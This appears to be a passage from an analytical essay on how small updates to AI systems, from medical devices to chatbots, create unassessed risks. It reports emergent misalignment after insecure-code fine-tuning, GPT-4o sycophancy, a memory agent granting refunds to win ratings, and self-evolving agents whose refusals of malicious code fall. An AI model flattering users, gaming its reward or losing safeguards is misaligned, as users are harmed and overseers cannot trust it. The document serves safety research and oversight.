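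None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32 per cent gave no date, and 73 per cent did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional. The database classed two events as deaths, but both reports indicated that the device had not caused the death.

Better forms would help only to a limited extent, because many AI failures are not visible in a single case. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80 per cent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have worked perfectly. But if it gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly wrong. Babic and colleagues note that neither concept drift nor covariate shift counts as an adverse event under the reporting rules. They suggest that manufacturers report changes in training data and conditions of use every three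 months.

A later study suggests that public reports give little warning of recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled by August 2024. For 22 of the 43, they found no report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries. Half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation. Manufacturers may have had warnings that they did not publish. Also, 29 of the recalled devices combined software with hardware, so the AI was not necessarily at fault.

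### Language models and the limits of testing

A provider that builds on a language model can look for changes in the model without waiting to see whether anyone is harmed. It can keep a set of messages with known answers and send them to the model every week. Suppose the clinic's provider does this with 500 messages and 20 of the results differ from last month's, with 15 going from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If the model's overall accuracy had not really changed, a split at least this bad would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

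Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the provider should first repeat the test on an unchanged version to see how much the results normally vary. The provider also needs to grade the answers consistently. If a second language model does the grading and the supplier updates it, the scores may change even though the clinic's tool has not. Afdideh and colleagues suggest keeping earlier versions running in the background and investigating if they start to disagree with the current one more often. This method works on real messages as well as stored ones, but only if the supplier still offers the earlier version.

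Stored messages reveal changes in the model but not changes in the clinic, such as patients starting to write about a new infection or the nurse no longer checking. Detecting small changes also still takes many tests. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates that ruling out a rise from 45 to 46 per cent in how often an unwanted event occurs would take about 23,000 trials on average, using a test that rarely misses a rise or reports a false one. Singh also proves that passing a finite test cannot by itself assure how a system will behave once observation stops. This is a reason to continue some monitoring for as long as the system is in use, however thorough the tests before release.

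### What would settle the question

There is good evidence that the statistical methods work on simulated changes and public datasets, but much less evidence that they prevent harm. Feng, Phillips and colleagues found very few evaluations of continuous monitoring on medical data. One reason is that hospitals often randomly shift the dates in public patient records to protect privacy, which obscures the changes a monitor is supposed to detect.

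Researchers could start with hospitals that know when they changed a scanner, a treatment guideline or a supplier, and replay their records with the true dates. They would set the alarm thresholds beforehand, give each monitoring method the data in the order the hospital received it, and include each outcome only from the day it became known. This would show how long each method took to detect the change and how many false alarms it gave.

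A study in working hospitals would then have to measure whether the warnings came in time. For each exceedance, researchers would record when it began, when the monitor raised an alarm, when staff acted, and when the first patient came to harm. An independent team would need to search for exceedances that the monitor missed, for example by checking a random sample of cases every month. If 50 exceedances led to harm and staff acted in time in 45 others, monitoring would have prevented harm in just under half of the 95. If most failures happened because outcomes took too long to appear, hospitals would need stronger safeguards to stop errors from reaching patients. If most happened because staff ignored alarms, fewer and better alarms might be enough.

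## Why changes outside the limits can create risks nobody assessed

A small change to a system can create a large risk. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages a week, 50 of them urgent, and an update to its tool alters only 1 rating in 200, or five a week. If all five are urgent messages that the new version ranks too low, the miss rate rises by 10 percentage points, although 99.5 per cent of the ratings are unchanged.

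The clinic could at least discover this by counting misses, because the provider already listed missed urgent messages as a hazard. A small change is a bigger problem when it creates a hazard nobody listed. This can happen in several ways, and the evidence ranges from a hypothetical hospital example to controlled experiments and failures in widely used products.

### When one system's output is another's input

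Schnurr, writing for CERRE, describes a hospital in which one vendor recalibrates its surgical risk scores, making them more accurate for elderly patients. This change can still take two other systems outside their assessed limits: the ward alarm, which uses the scores to set its thresholds, and the system that suggests doses of anaesthetic. A fourth system, which helps to allocate intensive care beds, relies partly on the alarm's output, so its advice could get worse too.

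Schnurr gives no figures, but one can easily construct a case in which more accurate scores lead to worse care. Suppose the old scores overstated the risk for many elderly patients, so the ward alarm gave them tight thresholds. The alarm's vendor tested the looser thresholds only on patients with low scores, most of whom were younger. After the recalibration, many elderly patients also have low scores and get the loose thresholds. If 200 of them deteriorate in a year, and the alarm warns staff in time for 90 per cent under the tight thresholds but only 75 per cent under the loose ones, the number without a timely warning rises from 20 to 50. Because the alarm rates these patients as stable, the fourth system may then give their intensive care beds to others.

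The hospital could test all four systems together by replaying a year of patient records through them before it accepts the new scores, which would probably reveal the late alarms. This works if one organisation controls the connections between the systems. Reid and colleagues divide agents into those that one organisation governs, those that several organisations run under shared rules, and those that interact on the open internet with no common authority. In the last two groups, some failures arise between agents where no single organisation can prevent them. The hospital is in a fairly good position because it can disconnect a system, but it may not be able to make a vendor delay an update.

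### How small losses add up

Small losses can add up when a provider compares each version only with the last one. If each update lowers a tool's sensitivity by 0.01, twelve updates take it from 0.80 to 0.68. Comparing each version with a fixed reference, using AEGIS's margin of 0.015, would stop the second update, because the total loss would then be 0.02.

Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". It can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulation, a manufacturer keeps proposing new versions, and an automatic rule decides which to approve. An update is acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than 0.05 and at least one improves.

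The first simulation was designed to produce bio-creep. Each proposal was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. Each step was acceptable by itself, but two consecutive steps lowered both measures by 0.0125. The table shows the average results after 200 rounds.

| Rule for approving an update | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
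|---|---|---|
| Approve none (keep the first version) | 0.787 | 0.788 |
| Compare it with the last approved version | 0.719 | 0.715 |
| Compare it with the first version | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Compare it with every approved version and limit the errors | 0.781 | 0.778 |

Every test has some chance of approving a bad update, and the last rule limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. If this limit is spread evenly across the window, each test can have an error rate of about 1.3 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the simpler rules. A new version must also be acceptable compared with every earlier one, so the manufacturer cannot let performance decline through a series of small changes.

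Comparing each version only with the first worked well in the first simulation but badly in a second, where the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. Under that rule, the final version scored 0.749 on both measures, compared with 0.799 under the error-limiting rule. The first version had scored only 0.697, so a later version could lose much of the improvement and still beat it. Comparison with the first version prevents a system from becoming much worse than it was at the start, but patients can still lose earlier gains. The FDA's advice to compare each version with both the original and the previous one partly addresses this problem.

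These simulations mostly assume that the patients stay the same. When Feng and colleagues let the relative merits of the versions change over time, the error-limiting rule did worse than freezing the software, with an average sensitivity of 0.687 against 0.712. They also found that no rule of this kind could limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit from good updates. They suggest that experts could examine the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule. This resembles the periodic check for cumulative change that Schnurr proposes.

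### When a system learns from its own output

A change can also grow when a system's outputs become its later training data. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of some behaviour by the same factor. If that factor is 0.8, the behaviour falls to about a tenth of its original frequency after ten rounds. If it is 1.3, the behaviour becomes about 14 times as common, yet a test after the first round would show only a 30 per cent rise in something rare, which is easy to dismiss.

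OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case, although a harmless one. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI eventually traced this to "Nerdy", an optional personality for the chatbot. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model to produce the responses that a reward signal scores highly. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal for Nerdy favoured responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin".

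The habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI then found many creature words in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, and explained that developers can reinforce a habit by reusing a model's own responses as training data. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the new model had the habit too.

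OpenAI did not publish a comparison that separates the effect of the reused responses from that of the original reward. This makes the case good evidence that a reward meant for one setting can change behaviour in others, but weaker evidence for the loop. OpenAI could filter the creature words out of its training data once it knew about them. A habit of ranking short messages too low would be harder to filter out, because there is no word to search for.

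Article 15(4) of the AI Act sets a duty to control feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. On a plain reading, this duty would not cover a similar case, because OpenAI trained each of these models before releasing it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples for a particular task. By 2024, Qi and colleagues had reported that it could weaken a model's safety training even when users did not intend it to.

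Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also gave "misaligned" answers, meaning harmful answers its developer did not intend, to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, up from 0 per cent before the fine-tuning. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

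A provider that fine-tuned a model to write code would naturally test its code, but would have little reason to test its answers on unrelated subjects such as marriage.

The researchers also fine-tuned models in much the same way on secure code, and these did not become broadly misaligned. The two training sets contained the same 6,000 tasks, so a provider could not have identified the dangerous version by the number of examples. The EU's compute threshold for modified models would not have helped either, since both versions were far below it.

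There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen in an ordinary product. No sensible provider would train a model only on insecure code. The training examples were synthetic, and another language model graded the answers. Betley and colleagues accept that their questions may not predict practical harm. They also cite a study in which the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure, far more than a provider would include by accident.

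One study makes that last point less reassuring. In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the usual questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, as in the training examples.

| Model | Share of training examples with insecure code | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers in code format |
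|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when only 5 per cent of the training data was insecure code, the model still gave some misaligned answers to questions that resembled the training examples. The researchers also tried to repair a misaligned model by training it on 10,000 harmless conversations. It then passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers in code format. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

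The mixtures also show that risk does not always rise with the amount of bad data. On average, models trained on a larger share of insecure code gave more misaligned answers in code format, but on some individual questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and chance did not explain the difference.

Several people worked on both studies, but others have reproduced the basic effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent, depending on the method. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues that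 produced broad misalignment using rewards with no harmful content. If that happens in ordinary training, providers cannot prevent it just by removing harmful examples.

### Agents that change themselves

In the fine-tuning experiments, someone chose the training data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead studies agents that change themselves as they work, by retraining their models or altering their memory, tools or workflows.

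An agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software problems for three rounds and kept notes on strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for malicious code. With the notes, it refused only 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests that succeeded in getting malicious code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, although the underlying model had not changed.

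In another experiment, software searched for the best way to organise an agent's work on programming tasks. After 20 rounds, the best workflow made three separate attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. With this seemingly harmless change, refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The repeated attempts may explain most of the fall. If the agent refuses only when all three attempts end in refusal, and the attempts are independent, it will refuse 0.363³ = 4.8 per cent of the time. The researchers also found that the combining step tended to favour more detailed answers, including more detailed malicious code.

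In tests of eight models, agents that made a tool for one task and reused it in another acted unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of cases. But the researchers built each of the 25 cases around a known security weakness, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

Gradual changes are easier to monitor than sudden ones. Models that retrained on their own data became less safe gradually, so a provider that tested them regularly could see the trend. A customer service agent with a memory behaved steadily for 50 rounds but was much worse by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. The test was small, with ten queries every ten rounds, but it shows that a warning level may not help, because a provider cannot project a trend from results that are still normal.

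When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes only as a reference, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original rate. Erasing the notes should restore the old behaviour, but the agent would lose what it had learned. A provider could instead run a fixed set of dangerous requests after each new batch of notes and delete the batch if refusals fell. This test would probably have caught the decline in the coding agent's refusals, but it would not catch a bad habit with refunds unless the provider had thought to test for one.

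### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

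OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company tested a new version of its model before release. Automated tests covered mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. Experts talked to the model, and a small group of ordinary users tried it. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though some covered subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated results were good and the users liked it, so OpenAI released it.

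A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. Users often like a model that agrees with them, so sycophancy may well have improved the trial's results.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This is a plausible example of changes interacting within one product, but the explanation remains tentative because OpenAI did not publish an experiment that added the changes one at a time.

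It is also unclear how much harm the update did. The software developer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make important life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. OpenAI acknowledged possible risks to mental health but did not report how many people, if any, were harmed. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one in a million of them to do something dangerous, that would have been 500 people.

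OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. Afterwards, the company added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if the numerical results were good.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

A year later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which involved retraining a model.

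- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it for the rest of the session, and Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep responses short, which made the code worse in combination with other instructions. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

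The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem with the instruction about length. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed instructions one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop.

A drop of that size is hard to detect. If it means that the share of tasks completed fell from 70 to 67 per cent, a developer would need to run about 1,470 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing it, even if it knew the old rate exactly and accepted a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so at first Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

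These were losses of quality, and Anthropic reported no injuries or security breaches. But an edit to a medical agent's instructions could pass narrow tests in the same way and have worse consequences.

### Updates that stayed safe or reduced risk

People investigate and publish failures more often than uneventful updates, so nobody can tell from cases like these how often small changes go wrong. Version 2 of Fibresolve was about as accurate as version 1, despite large technical changes. The models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. A rule that delayed every change would also have delayed the quick fixes to GPT-4o, leaving the sycophantic version in use for longer.

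In one of the simulations by Feng and colleagues, the manufacturer retrained its model as more patient data arrived. The frozen version stayed at a specificity of 0.688 and a sensitivity of 0.574, while the updated versions ended at about 0.95 on both. Sensitivity averaged 0.922 over the whole period when updates were not tested, compared with 0.825 under the error-limiting rule, because that rule took longer to approve good updates. The simulation exaggerates the benefit for a mature product, since the first model had learned from very few patients. Still, a provider can also harm patients by keeping an old version.

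Most small updates are probably fairly safe. The difficulty is that a provider cannot pick out the dangerous ones by their size.

### Whether the usual precautions would have worked

Providers and regulators can limit the size of each change, release it to a few users first, or repeat all the tests before release. The table gives a judgement of how well each precaution would have worked.

| Case | Limit on the size of each change | Staged release | Full retesting |
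|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital pathway | No, since the systems that got worse did not change | Perhaps, if one ward tried the new scores first | Only if the hospital tested all four systems together |
| Bio-creep | Only if the limit applied to the total change | Unlikely, because each loss is small | Yes, if it included comparisons with earlier versions |
| Goblins | No | Unlikely at first | Only if somebody thought to count the words |
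| Fine-tuning on insecure code | No, since the same amount of secure code did no such harm | Probably, if users reported the answers | Often, but diluted data could hide the problem |
| Agent with a memory | No, since one refund was enough | No, because the agent changed after release | Only if the provider repeated it during use |
| GPT-4o | Probably not, since OpenAI expected a subtle change | Not with the measures OpenAI used | Not with the tests OpenAI had |
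| Claude Code's length instruction | No, since it was a couple of sentences | Perhaps, after enough complaints | Yes, with the broader tests |

Limits on size work least well, mainly because the size of an edit or a training set is a poor measure of its effects. They might still be useful for deciding which updates get the most resource-intensive tests, as long as small updates get some tests too.

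Staged release exposes fewer people to a fault, even when it does not reveal the fault any sooner. If OpenAI had given the update to 1 per cent of users for a week, 99 per cent would have avoided it. But the company would also have received about 99 per cent fewer complaints, so it might have taken longer to notice the pattern. Staged release therefore works best if somebody reads a sample of conversations from the first group instead of waiting for complaints.

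Full retesting is the strongest of the three, but it can only repeat tests that exist. OpenAI could have run all its release tests on GPT-4o again and got the same good results. A provider also needs some tests that are not tied to its list of hazards. For example, it could have experts use the system freely, compare the old and new versions on a large random sample of real requests, and look into any surprising difference. OpenAI's experts did notice something, which suggests that such testing can work if the provider is prepared to act on a vague result. Such testing would be less likely to find the behaviour that Dubiński and colleagues uncovered, unless some of the requests happened to resemble the training data.

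### What would settle the question

Researchers need a sample of ordinary updates. Several developers could submit every update they made in a year, with measures of its size, such as the computing power it used and the share of responses to a stored set of requests that it changed. An independent team that did not know the sizes would then compare the system before and after each update and search for hazards missing from the developer's list.

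If the team examined 300 small updates and found no serious new hazard, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such updates create one that it is able to find. Exempting small updates might then be reasonable for products where a rate of about that size is acceptable. If serious hazards turned up about as often in small updates as in large ones, regulators would do better to base the tests on what an update affects, such as a reward signal, a safeguard or another company's system.

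Predicting which behaviours an update might damage would also help developers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity in response to a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Researchers could test whether this is useful in practice by publishing predictions before a series of routine updates and checking whether the predicted problems appear. If the predictions were good, developers could focus their tests on the questions most likely to produce misaligned answers.

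Connected systems need a separate study. Hospitals could run the same past patients' records through a whole chain of systems before and after each vendor's update, then count how often an update that passed its own tests made another system worse, and by how much. If ten hospitals did this for a year, they could replace Schnurr's hypothetical example with a measured rate.
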